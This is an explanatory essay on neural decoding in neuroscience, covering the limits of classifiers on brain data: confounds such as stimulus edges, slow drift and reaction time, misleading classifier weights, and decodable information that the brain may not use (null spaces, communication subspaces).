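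The objection to more powerful classifiers is that they may perform the computation that the experimenter wants to attribute to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues trace this worry in brain imaging to Kamitani and Tong, and quote a later warning from Naselaris and colleagues that a sufficiently powerful nonlinear classifier could decode almost any feature from the information implicit in a brain region. Such a classifier, trained on activity in the retina, might recognise cats by doing much of the processing that the visual system normally does. Machine learning researchers have the same worry about probes, and some run control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels.

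Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers who use a probe to estimate mutual information should choose the best-performing one they can find, since a weaker probe gives a looser bound. But they also point out a difficulty for this approach. A language model computes its internal states from a sentence, so by the data processing inequality those states can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does.

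How powerful a decoder should be depends on what the researcher wants to measure. There is no reason to restrict the decoder when testing whether a brain region carries any information about the category, provided the test data are separate. But a powerful decoder gives the wrong answer about what a later neuron could extract in one step. Researchers run into difficulty when they call information "explicit" because a linear classifier found it, and then take this as evidence that the brain reads it the same way.

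Ritchie and colleagues object that linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they will use any combination of activities that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain combines them that way. A classifier with one weight per voxel can combine the activities in many ways. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a linear classifier trained on responses to a set of pictures of cats and dogs, then tested on new responses to the same pictures. It should succeed even with recordings from the retina. The retina has no simple boundary between cats and dogs in general, but the classifier only has to separate those particular pictures. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, researchers would have to test the classifier on pictures of other cats and dogs.

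### The best-decoded region

The region with the highest score is not necessarily the one that matters most for the category. Ritchie and colleagues cite an fMRI experiment by Seymour and colleagues (2009) in which classification accuracy for motion was 86% in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 65% in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. If the two directions were equally common and errors were equally likely for each, these accuracies would correspond to 0.42 and 0.07 bits of information, a sixfold difference in favour of the less specialised area. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference, because the two areas may differ in their underlying organisation.

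The ranking is surprising given electrode recordings from monkeys. *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex* (Wang, Merriam and colleagues, 2014) cites recordings in which about 85% of neurons in area MT prefer a particular direction of motion, and neurons with similar preferences are grouped in columns. In V1, only 20% to 30% of neurons prefer a particular direction, and they are not grouped in columns by preference.

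They investigated the discrepancy by showing volunteers dots that drifted in one of eight directions inside a ring-shaped window. A linear classifier again did better in V1 and its neighbours V2 and V3 than in MT+, even with equal numbers of voxels. Oddly, though, the voxels in these early areas that corresponded to the edge of the window responded most when the dots moved inward from that edge. When the dots moved right, for example, the response was strongest at the left edge.

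To test whether the preferences were a fixed feature of the cortex, the researchers replaced the ring-shaped window with two circles on either side of the point where the volunteers were looking. The preferences followed the edges of the new windows. A classifier could therefore decode the direction of motion from where the response was strongest. MT+ showed no sign of this bias, which accounts for its lower score. Wang and colleagues conclude that decoding motion from fMRI depends little, if at all, on how direction-selective neurons are arranged.

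The voxel patterns in V1 differed with the direction of motion, so V1 did contain information about direction. But the amount of information doesn't measure V1's importance for seeing motion, and even a perfect measurement of mutual information wouldn't change that. By the data processing inequality, no visual area can carry more information about a picture than the retina that supplies it, so a ranking by available information would always put the retina first or tied for first.

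Linear decodability avoids that problem, since later areas can make information easier to extract. It also sometimes agrees with other evidence: Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that object categories are usually easier to decode from the inferior temporal cortex than from early visual areas, and other research strongly links the inferior temporal cortex to recognising objects. But an fMRI classifier works on voxels. How easily it can separate two voxel patterns depends on what a downstream neuron could read, but also on how the neurons are laid out and on accidents like the edge of a window.

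Successful decoding by itself does not narrow down the candidates much either. In *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025) reliably decoded whether something was moving toward or away from the viewer, both from V1 and from all three motion areas they examined.

### When decoding fails

The data processing inequality does not justify inferring that information is absent when a classifier fails to decode it. A low score sets a low lower bound on the information but no upper bound. The exclusive-or code is an artificial example, and the face patches of macaques, small areas of the temporal lobe that respond selectively to faces, provide a real one.

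In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) decoded both fMRI patterns and the firing of individual neurons in the face patches. MVPA stands for multivariate pattern analysis, another name for decoding. Neuroskeptic's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* describes the design. The monkeys saw photographs of five men, each from five angles. Four monkeys had electrodes and five had scans, with one monkey in both groups.

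The classifier could decode the angle of the face from the fMRI patterns in every patch, which agreed with the recordings from single neurons. It could not decode which man was in the photograph, even though neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain carried a lot of information about identity. In one patch, called AL, the neurons carried both kinds of information, but fMRI picked up only the angle.

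Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering. Neurons that prefer the same angle tend to be close together, while those that prefer the same person are more scattered. A voxel adds up the activity of all the neurons inside it, so scattered preferences mostly cancel. As a rough illustration, if each of the 40,000 neurons in a voxel preferred one of two men at random, the typical imbalance between the two groups would be 200 neurons (the square root of 40,000), or 0.5% of the total. A classifier would have to detect a difference of about that size through the scanner's noise, although an observer with access to the individual neurons could easily identify the man.

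Researchers usually guard against a false negative by checking that the method can find something else in the same data. Here it found the angle, so a researcher without electrodes might have concluded that the scans were good enough and that the patches distinguish angles but not people. De-Wit and colleagues criticise a similar conclusion about the parahippocampal place area. Kravitz, Peng and Baker had decoded the spatial layout of scenes from that region but not their semantic content, and argued from this that the region represents layout and not content. De-Wit and colleagues reply that a few neurons scattered through the region might respond to the content without detectably affecting the voxels.

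*Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that faces could be decoded from fMRI in people, so the failure in macaques isn't a general limit of the method. The researchers used a scanning sequence optimised to improve the signal from the front of the temporal lobe. The species, the familiarity of the faces and the scanning all differed from the macaque experiment, so it is hard to say which of them explains the different result.

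## What the classifier may be reading instead of the category

A classifier can use any difference between the patterns under one label and those under another, and the category is seldom the only thing that differs. Suppose volunteers press a button with the left hand whenever they see a face and with the right hand whenever they see a house. A classifier trained on the motor cortex would separate faces from houses very well by decoding which hand they used.

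The hand is a *confound*, a variable that varies with the category and that a classifier can decode instead. The motor cortex carries information about the pictures in Shannon's sense, because in this experiment the hand predicts the picture. But that information would vanish if the experimenter assigned the hands at random. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, treat uncertainty about the source of decoded information as a fundamental limitation of the method. This uncertainty has been a problem even in V1, where neuroscientists know a good deal about what the neurons respond to.

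### Decoding the tilt of stripes from V1

Many neurons in V1 respond best to lines of a particular orientation, and neurons with the same preference sit together in narrow columns. A voxel 2.5 mm across contains about 25 of these columns, according to *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*. The preferences inside each voxel should largely cancel out, as the scattered preferences for individual men did in the macaque face patches.

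Yet classifiers can decode orientation from V1. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four volunteers a ring filled with stripes at one of eight orientations, and trained linear classifiers on 400 voxels, each 3 mm across, from V1 and its neighbour V2. The root mean square error was between 18° and 31°, depending on the volunteer, compared with about 53° for guessing. For two volunteers, a classifier trained on one day's scans did almost as well on scans from a month or more later.

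Kamitani and Tong suggested that voxels sample the columns unevenly. If 13 of a voxel's 25 columns prefer stripes that lean left and 12 prefer stripes that lean right, the voxel responds slightly more to the left-leaning ones. A classifier can add up hundreds of these weak biases. Kamitani and Tong tested this idea by simulating a row of columns. Decoding was poor when the columns were perfectly regular, but with small random irregularities it was about as accurate as in the real scans. The simulation made the explanation plausible without showing that real voxels work this way. If they do, fMRI can pick up structures smaller than a voxel, which is a large part of why the result attracted interest.

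A rival explanation is that the classifier uses V1's large-scale map of the visual field. Neighbouring parts of V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and voxels tend to respond slightly more to stripes that point toward the centre of gaze. As *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* explains, left-leaning stripes point roughly toward the centre in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so they activate those two quarters of the map more strongly, while right-leaning stripes activate the other two more strongly. A classifier could therefore decode the tilt from which quarters were more active, without any signal from the columns.

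Kamitani and Tong had tested for something like this. They divided the visual field into 16 wedges and evened out the average response of the voxels in each wedge. The mean error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°, so they concluded that most of the information was local. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018) cites a later experiment that gave evidence against this. Shifting the scanner's slices by half a voxel, or 1 mm, did not change the classifier's accuracy, though the shift should have ruined it if the classifier depended on which columns fell into which voxel.

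Researchers who favour the fine-scale explanation have used spirals to control for the large-scale map. Everywhere in the visual field, the lines of one spiral lean 45° to one side of the direction toward the centre, and those of the other lean 45° to the other side. Both differ from that direction by the same angle, so a preference for lines pointing at the centre cannot separate them. *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (Alink, Krugliak and colleagues, 2013) concludes that decoding can succeed without a map across the whole of V1.

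### The edges of the stimulus

The third explanation is that the classifier reads the edges of the stimulus. Near the boundary where the stripes end, the image contains a mixture of orientations and spacings that depends on the angle between the stripes and the boundary. Roth and colleagues fed striped images into a computer model of V1 and, at each location, added up the responses of units preferring every orientation. The totals should have been the same for all stripe orientations, but they were larger for stripes pointing toward the centre. Softening the edge does not remove this effect, because any change in contrast produces it and a gradual change only spreads it over a larger area.

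The model also predicted, as the column explanation did not, that V1 voxels would prefer different stripes depending on the pattern through which people saw them. With concentric rings, the voxels should prefer stripes that point toward the centre, and with wedges, stripes at right angles to that direction. Scans of thirteen volunteers matched this prediction. A classifier trained on the ring trials and tested on the wedge trials, or the reverse, scored below chance. When the researchers shifted the labels of one set by 90°, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained and tested on the same pattern.

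That is strong evidence that edges can dominate orientation decoding. If the classifier had been using signals from columns, replacing rings with wedges should have made little difference. Smaller voxels average over fewer columns, so they should have strengthened any such signal, but 0.9 mm voxels showed no sign of one. But the rings and wedges put edges almost everywhere in the image, while the stimulus in the 2005 experiment had only an inner and an outer edge.

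V1 also seems to have a real large-scale orientation map, in addition to the imitation of one that edges produce. In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) analysed the responses of eight people who had each seen at least 9,000 photographs. They first removed everything that a model with no orientation preferences could predict, which should include the effects of edges. What remained still contained a large-scale map favouring lines that point toward the centre of gaze. The researchers did not train a classifier, and they describe the debate over which scale classifiers exploit as unresolved. They think the signal probably mixes coarse and fine components in proportions that depend on voxel size, scanning method and stimulus.

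The case for a large coarse component is now good, but how much the columns contribute remains open. How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Kamitani and Tong also showed volunteers two overlapping sets of stripes and could decode which set they were attending to. As Roth and colleagues acknowledge, attention must have changed the activity in V1 whatever the scale of the signal. But other researchers have decoded orientation from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and V1, and inferred that its neurons are tuned to orientation. They showed the stripes inside a ring, so edges could have produced the result even if none of the neurons were tuned.

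*Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts* later used the edge effect to compare perception with memory. Volunteers either looked at stripes behind one of the two patterns or held the orientation in memory. The choice of pattern affected decoding while they were looking, but not while they were remembering. The signal decoded during memory therefore can't be a simple copy of the one decoded during perception, even though a classifier can predict the same orientation from both.

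### Difficulty and reaction time

Some confounds come from the volunteer's behavior. Suppose a region is more active the longer a person works on a trial. Ann is slower with rule A, and Ben is slower with rule B by the same amount. Averaged over both people, the region responds equally to the two rules, so a traditional analysis finds no difference. A classifier trained separately on each person can still use the difference, because its accuracy doesn't depend on which rule produced more activity. If it scores 65% for each person, the group average is also 65%.

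Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) described this problem in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* and found a case of it in their own data. A standard decoding analysis appeared to show that parts of the prefrontal cortex represented which rule a volunteer was following, though the traditional analysis showed no effect. Reaction times for the rules were balanced across the group but not within each volunteer, and when they controlled for reaction time, the decoding result disappeared. They ask whether earlier reports of rule representations have the same explanation, which one dataset can't settle. In a passage that Discover quotes, they object only to claims that a region *represents* something, not to claims that its activity predicts behaviour.

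Difficulty may also change patterns in regions where it doesn't change the average signal. *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal* describes a task in which volunteers compared directions of motion. In all seven visual areas examined, patterns from blocks of equal difficulty were more alike than patterns from easy and hard blocks. The experimenters made the task harder by reducing the angle between the directions, so the patterns available to the classifier may have reflected the motion itself as well as the difficulty.

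### Slow drift

Brain recordings drift over minutes, whatever the person is looking at. If an experimenter shows all the dogs in one block and all the pianos in another, each category coincides with a different part of the drift.

*The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) traced a well-known result to this cause. Another team had recorded EEG (electroencephalography, which measures voltages on the scalp) while showing six people objects from 40 categories, with all 50 pictures of a category in one block. The team reported 82.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 2.5%. The test trials came from the same blocks as the training trials.

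Li and colleagues ran the published code on the published data and got about 93% accuracy. When they filtered out the slow components of the signal, below 14 Hz, accuracy fell to 32.4%. They then recorded six new people, using both the block design and a version that presented the categories in random order. With random order, every classifier they tried performed at chance.

Their most informative test used the randomly ordered recordings again. They gave all the trials in a block the same arbitrary label, although the block contained pictures from many categories. Without the filter, accuracy was nearly perfect, so the classifiers could identify the block. In the original design, that was enough to identify the category.

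Defenders of the block design reply that the new recording sessions were too long and the data unusually contaminated by drift, but that doesn't explain the drop from 93% to 32.4%, which occurred in the original recordings. The filter could also have removed some slow responses to the pictures, so the drop alone is not conclusive. The remaining 32.4% doesn't prove that the classifier had found the categories either, because on the new recordings one classifier could still identify arbitrary block labels well above chance after filtering.

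### Movement

In the button-press example, the task required the movement, but volunteers also move without instruction. In the orientation experiment, their eyes might have drifted along the stripes, shifting the image and changing activity throughout V1. The classifier could then have decoded the eye movement.

Kamitani and Tong checked whether eye movements could explain the result by showing separate sets of stripes to the left and right of the point where the volunteers were looking. Each half of the brain receives its visual input from the opposite side. Activity in one hemisphere predicted the orientation of the stripes on the opposite side with 96.1% accuracy, but on the same side with only 54.9%, where chance was 50%. An eye movement would have shifted both sets of stripes together, so it could not easily have produced this difference. The check doesn't rule out the edge explanation,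 because each set of stripes had edges.

### Overlap between training and test material

A classifier can also score well on new trials because they are too similar to the trials it was trained on. This has become a serious problem for systems that reconstruct what a person is looking at. These systems predict a description of the picture from brain activity, then pass it to a text-to-image model, which is trained to generate realistic pictures from descriptions.

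In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined recent systems that reconstruct photographs from brain activity. The systems had been developed on a large collection of scans called the Natural Scenes Dataset, and they performed poorly on a different dataset designed so that the training and test sets had different categories. If the training and test sets both contain many giraffes, a system only has to recognise "giraffe" in the brain activity, and the image model can supply a giraffe, some grass and a sky. The result may look like a reconstruction of the photograph while containing little more information than the category label.

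Looking at the pictures won't reveal this, because the image model makes everything look realistic. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, notes that researchers have obtained convincing pictures even from randomised brain data, by generating many and keeping the best. A better test is to use each reconstruction to pick out the original from a set of candidates. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with 100 candidates, where a genuine reconstruction might identify the original about 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1%. The candidates have to be similar, because if only one of them shows a giraffe, knowing the category is enough to pick it out.

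### Why large weights do not mark the information

Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against using a classifier's weights to locate the information it decodes, because the voxels with the largest weights may not carry the most information. In their example, a voxel that carries no information about the category can still receive a large weight because it helps the classifier cancel noise in other voxels.

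Let s be +1 for a face and −1 for a house, and let n be noise that varies from trial to trial and has nothing to do with the picture. One channel records the category plus the noise, and a second records only the noise, at half strength:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n/2.

A linear classifier can recover the category perfectly by computing x₁ − 2x₂, which equals s. Its weights are 1 and −2, so x₂, the channel with no information about the picture, has the larger weight in magnitude. A map of the weights would therefore highlight the wrong place.

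Haufe and colleagues proposed a standard correction in 2014. For a single classifier, it amounts to replacing each channel's weight with the covariance between that channel and the classifier's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If faces and houses are equally common in this example, the output s has a covariance of 1 with the first channel and 0 with the second, so the corrected map points to the correct channel. The correction needs a reliable estimate of how the channels vary together, which is hard to get with thousands of voxels and a few hundred trials. If the classifier is reading a confound, the corrected map will show where the confound is.

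Small weights can mislead as well. If two voxels carry nearly the same information, the fitting procedure may give one a large weight and the other almost none. A slightly different set of trials might reverse the two weights. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* cites this run-to-run variability as one reason not to infer from a trained classifier which regions matter most for a task.

### Remedies and their costs

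The best protection against drift is to mix the categories in random order. In fMRI this makes each trial harder to measure, because the blood response to one picture overlaps with the response to the next. Experimenters who need blocks can hold out whole blocks for testing, but they should also vary the order of the categories. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one unfiltered recording could beat chance on another when the categories came in the same order in both, but fell to chance when the order changed.

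Researchers need to balance confounds such as response hand within each volunteer, because balancing them across the group does not protect a decoding analysis. This requires more conditions, which leaves fewer trials for each. Reaction time is harder to balance because the volunteer determines it. Todd and colleagues recommend using linear regression to estimate how much of each voxel's activity varies with reaction time and subtract it. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* reports a check of this type, in which brain patterns related to reward and difficulty remained after the effects of reaction time were removed.

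The regression should estimate the relationship from the training trials only, or information from the test trials will leak into the training. It can also remove real signal. If one rule takes longer because a region has to do more work to apply it, then reaction time and the region's real contribution vary together, and subtracting the effect of reaction time removes part of that contribution. When decoding fails after such a correction, the experimenter can't tell whether the original result was spurious or the correction removed a real effect.

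Another check is to train the classifier on the suspected confound instead of brain data. Kamitani and Tong trained their linear classifier on the brightness of the pixels in the striped images, and it performed poorly, so simple differences in brightness could not explain the result. But this kind of check covers only the variables that someone has thought to test. Kamitani and Tong had tested for brightness, eye movements, overall activity and a preference for stripes pointing toward the centre in 2005, thirteen years before the experiment that swapped rings for wedges.

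## Why decodable information may go unused

Suppose an experimenter has removed every confound from the face and house experiment, and the classifier still separates the patterns. It must then be decoding information about faces and houses, but this doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses that information.

The retina holds at least as much visual information about whether a cat is in view as any later brain area does, but a later neuron could not easily read that information to guide action. Ritchie and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Cox, who argues that the problem of vision is therefore the format of the information.

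In a simplified retina, each cell reports the brightness of one spot as a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A single neuron takes a weighted sum of these numbers and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold, θ. No choice of weights and threshold makes the neuron fire for both a picture of a cat and its photographic negative but stay silent for both a picture of a dog and its negative. The brightness of any spot in a picture and its negative adds up to 1, so the neuron's two sums add up to T, the total of its weights. Firing for both cat pictures requires both sums to exceed θ, so T must be more than 2θ. But staying silent for both dog pictures requires neither sum to exceed θ, so T can be at most 2θ.

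Retinal cells respond more to contrast than to brightness, but a cat's image on the retina also changes in position, size and angle. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the retinal patterns for cats and dogs "hopelessly entangled". The brain does eventually use the category information in these patterns, after several stages of processing have rearranged it.

### The argument for the decoder's dictum

Researchers who rely on the decoder's dictum rarely spell out why decodability should be strong evidence of representation, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for them. It goes roughly like this:

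1. A classifier that succeeds on new trials has found information about the category in the brain activity.
2. If a population of neurons represents the category, there must be some way to decode the category from its activity.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that lets the system use it.
4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own readout to stand in for it.
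5. So if a linear classifier can decode the category, there is good evidence that the activity represents it.

Accurate classification of held-out trials supports the claim that brain activity carries information about the category. The dictum goes further and infers representation from decodability. The converse, that representations must be decodable, is hard to deny, because a code that nothing could decode wouldn't be a code. But the converse doesn't establish the dictum, because every representation in a region could be decodable even if most of what is decodable there represents nothing.

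The definition of representation is close to the philosopher Fred Dretske's, and Ritchie and colleagues do not rest their case on disputing it. They think the dictum fails even if information partly or wholly determines what a representation is about. The argument therefore depends on whether a linear classifier can substitute for the brain's readout.

The argument for using a linear classifier as a stand-in for the brain's own readout is that a neuron could compute the same kind of weighted sum. Unlike nonlinear classifiers, a linear classifier is supposed to be simple enough that the brain can decode any information it can.

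Two linear rules can give opposite answers for every picture if their weights have opposite signs. Software fits the classifier's weights to the experimenter's labels. Evolution and learning set the strengths of the connections in a brain, and they may not have arrived at a similar rule.

High accuracy doesn't show that the classifier's rule is similar to the brain's either. Suppose fifty units carry the same weak signal about the category, with equal and independent noise. The best linear classifier weights them equally, and let's say it is right 85% of the time. With weights picked at random between 0 and 1, a classifier would typically still be right about 82% of the time. Ritchie and colleagues cite a similar finding from psychology, where linear models of decisions can do surprisingly well with more or less arbitrary weights. A brain that read only ten of the fifty units could be right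 at most 68% of the time, even though the experimenter's classifier would still score 85%.

Ritchie and colleagues compare decoding experiments to brain–machine interfaces, which decode neural activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. The engineers who build these interfaces care mainly about whether the cursor goes where the user wants, and much less about whether their decoder resembles anything in the brain. Ritchie and colleagues think that decoding in cognitive neuroscience usually gives no better grounds for conclusions about how the brain works than these interfaces do. The disputes about V1 support this view, since neuroscientists couldn't settle what information classifiers were using even in an area they knew well.

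### Who receives the signal

De-Wit and colleagues' argument about receivers leads to a similar conclusion. They contrast the "experimenter-as-receiver" with the "cortex-as-receiver", which concerns what other brain areas can do with the signal.

A classifier and a downstream brain area often have different inputs. A neuron in V2 gets signals from a relatively small part of V1, while an fMRI classifier often combines voxels from all of it. The classifier might succeed by comparing opposite corners of the visual field, which no single neuron in V2 could do. Later areas draw on larger parts of the visual field, so some might be able to make the comparison, but researchers would have to show that they do.

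An experimenter can also use information about neurons that is unavailable to other neurons. V1 contains a map of the visual field, so the position of active tissue on a scan reveals where an object is. But a neuron in another area receives signals through its connections, and has no obvious way to detect whether two of the cells sending them are next to each other. The map may exist because short connections are efficient, and its layout may not convey anything to other neurons.

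De-Wit and colleagues cite patients whose maps seem intact although their spatial vision is poor as evidence that decodable information may go unused. One brain-damaged patient, DF, has a map in V1 from which an observer could work out how objects are arranged, yet she is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to each other. Another patient, AG, has a qualitatively normal map despite a large loss in her field of vision. These cases show that an observer can recover locations from V1 even when the patient cannot report or judge them. But damage elsewhere may have disrupted a readout that normally works, so healthy people may still use the same activity.

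With EEG and MEG, it isn't even clear that neurons receive the recorded signal. The sensors pick up the combined fields of millions of cells. Some researchers have argued that the coordinated activity behind these signals is a by-product, which de-Wit and colleagues compare to steam from a factory. A classifier trained on the steam might predict what the factory was making, even if none of the machines used the steam.

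### A model with two units

A small model shows how information can be decodable from a brain without being used. Suppose a volunteer's brain has two units, a and b, each of which indicates whether she is viewing a face or a house. Each unit is correct on 90% of face trials and 90% of house trials, and their errors are independent. Her behaviour depends only on a, so she presses the "face" button exactly when a indicates a face.

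An experimenter who records only unit b can decode the category with 90% accuracy. Unit b also predicts the volunteer's behaviour quite well. Both units are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of trials and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Because there are only two categories, the units also agree when both are wrong. Unit b therefore agrees with the button press on 82% of trials.

If the experimenter reversed b on every trial, the volunteer would press the same buttons, whereas reversing a instead would change every press.

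| | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when decoding the category | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the button press | 100% | 82% |
| Volunteer's accuracy after the unit is reversed | 10% | 90% |

Training a classifier on both units wouldn't show which one affects the volunteer's button presses. The units are equally reliable and their errors are independent, so with enough data a linear classifier would give them equal weights. Together they carry 0.74 bits about the category, because the picture is almost certainly a face when both indicate a face. The volunteer's button presses carry only 0.53 bits, the amount in unit a alone, because the extra information available to the experimenter doesn't affect them.

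Unit b matches the volunteer's behaviour so often only because both depend on the picture. On face trials alone, b is as likely to be right when the volunteer makes a mistake as when she doesn't. Comparing a decoder's errors with a volunteer's can therefore be more informative than comparing their accuracy.

### Activity that cancels out

In the model, b has no connection to behaviour, but information can also go unused when every neuron that carries it is strongly connected to the next stage. Suppose two neurons respond to faces with 3 and 1, and to houses with 1 and 3. A classifier that subtracts one response from the other separates the categories perfectly. A later neuron that adds the responses gets 4 for both categories, so its output doesn't distinguish them.

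The difference between the two patterns is (2, −2). If the later neuron's weights are r, a difference d doesn't change its weighted sum when r · d = 0, and here 1 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Neuroscientists call such differences *output-null*, and those that do change the sum *output-potent*. If N neurons feed M different weighted sums, their activity can vary in at least N − M independent directions without changing any of the sums. With 100 neurons and 10 sums, there are at least 90 such directions.

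Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, used this idea to explain how a monkey can prepare to move while holding still. The monkeys saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it. While they waited, activity in the motor cortex already depended on the direction of the coming reach, but muscle activity stayed largely unchanged. The connections between neurons can't change radically within milliseconds, so something else had to keep the cortical activity from causing a movement. Kaufman and colleagues found that the changes in motor cortex activity cancelled out in the readout to the muscles. A similar cancellation largely explained why so little preparatory activity passed from the dorsal premotor cortex to the primary motor cortex.

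An experimenter who decoded the reach direction during the wait would therefore be reading information that the muscles were not receiving, but the brain might still be using it. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation, even though it does not drive the muscles directly. Preparing a reach affects the reach that follows, so the motor cortex can use the information a moment later even if the muscles do not use it during the wait.

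The cancellation explanation of preparation also has critics. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on the experiment, Lebedev (2017) argues that the model appears to contradict some earlier results. Before this model, the standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity that stays below a threshold.

In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied a region that helps control the smooth eye movements monkeys make when they follow a moving object. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the movement, which is evidence against the activity cancelling out. They suggest instead that the region controls how strongly visual motion drives the eyes, so its activity can rise without moving them. Cancellation is therefore one way for neurons to be active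 without producing an output, and it may matter more in some regions than in others.

A readout can also depend on one category and not on another. Hennig and colleagues give the example of a person who must report the colour of a stimulus and ignore its orientation. Patterns for the same colour at different orientations are read out in the same way. A classifier might decode the orientation perfectly well from those patterns, even though the orientation would have no effect on the report.

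### Narrow channels between areas

Neurons in a later brain area may respond to only a few combinations of an earlier area's activity. Suppose 50 neurons in V2 all receive signals from 100 neurons in V1, but each V2 neuron responds to some mixture of the same three weighted sums of V1 activity. V2 then gets only three numbers from V1, however complicated the V1 pattern is. Neuroscientists call the patterns that affect those numbers a *communication subspace*.

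Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, recorded from V1 and V2 of macaques at the same time and studied how the responses in each area fluctuated from trial to trial. Only a small subset of V1 patterns was related to the fluctuations in V2, and these patterns were different from the largest fluctuations that V1 neurons shared with one another. The relationship between two groups of neurons within V1 was less selective.

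A communication subspace can exist between V1 and V2 even if all the neurons have connections between the areas, as Byron Yu, one of the researchers, explains in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019). The subspace depends on how the weights of those connections are arranged. Training a classifier only on V1 neurons that connect to V2 therefore wouldn't ensure that V2 receives the information the classifier decodes.

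If the V1 patterns for two categories differed only outside the subspace, a classifier could tell them apart, but V2 would receive none of the difference. The 2019 experiment makes this plausible but does not demonstrate it for any category. It measured correlations between fluctuations in the two areas, and V1 patterns uncorrelated with V2 activity might still affect another area, such as MT. The apparent width of the channel also depends partly on the recording. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* reproduces a narrow channel between V1 and V2 in a model, but finds that its measured width varies with the number of neurons modelled and sampled.

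*Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity patterns* (Semedo, Jasper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes signals going up the visual system from those coming back down. A classifier trained on everything recorded in V1 makes no such distinction, so it may decode something V1 has received from a later area rather than something V1 is sending on.

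### Copies, codes and timing

Redundant copies are a harder case because they make it less clear what "used" should mean. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments on a part of the mouse's premotor cortex that exists in both hemispheres. While the mouse waits to respond, activity on either side predicts its next movement. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern, but after they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period.

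Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. If changing one copy doesn't affect the movement, the other copy may be compensating. Unit b in the model, by contrast, would have no effect even if unit a stopped working. To distinguish a backup copy from an unused one, an experimenter has to consider both copies together.

The information may also be in a form that later brain areas don't respond to. De-Wit and colleagues point out that a neuron's firing rate could vary with the picture and still have no influence on later areas, if those areas respond to something else, such as the phase of the firing or synchrony across many cells. The rate might be a by-product, but a classifier trained on it would still succeed, and the experimenter might never look at the timing that affects later areas.

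Even a pattern in the right code may go unused if it comes at the wrong time. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area in mice and recorded the effect on the other. The set of neurons that each area affected in the other changed within about a tenth of a second. When the picture predicted a reward, the feedback to V1 changed even faster. Because they intervened, their results are stronger evidence that one area affects the other than a correlation between recordings could be. The results suggest that a pattern might affect a neuron at one moment and not at the next, even if a classifier could decode it equally well at both. In the simplest case, the pattern appears only after the volunteer has committed to a button, too late to affect the choice.

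### What the dictum's critics leave standing

Linear decoding reveals something about the format of information, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue, because a single later neuron could in principle read what the classifier found. Information about a cat in the retina, by contrast, needs several stages of processing before a single neuron could read it. If the connections needed to use linearly decodable information don't exist yet, learning might only have to adjust some weights rather than build several new stages.

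Ritchie and colleagues say that decoding alone cannot show that the brain is even able to use the information. I think the two positions are more similar than they look.

A neuron with the right inputs and weights could read the pattern, but this doesn't show that any neuron in that brain has them. The argument that a neuron could read the pattern is also weaker for fMRI than for recordings of single neurons, because no neuron takes voxels as its inputs.

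Another reply is that careful researchers never believed the dictum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, write that decoding indicates the presence of information, and that calling it a representation adds a claim about its function. Researchers then need to support that claim by showing how the information affects other regions and behaviour, which is very close to what the dictum's critics want.

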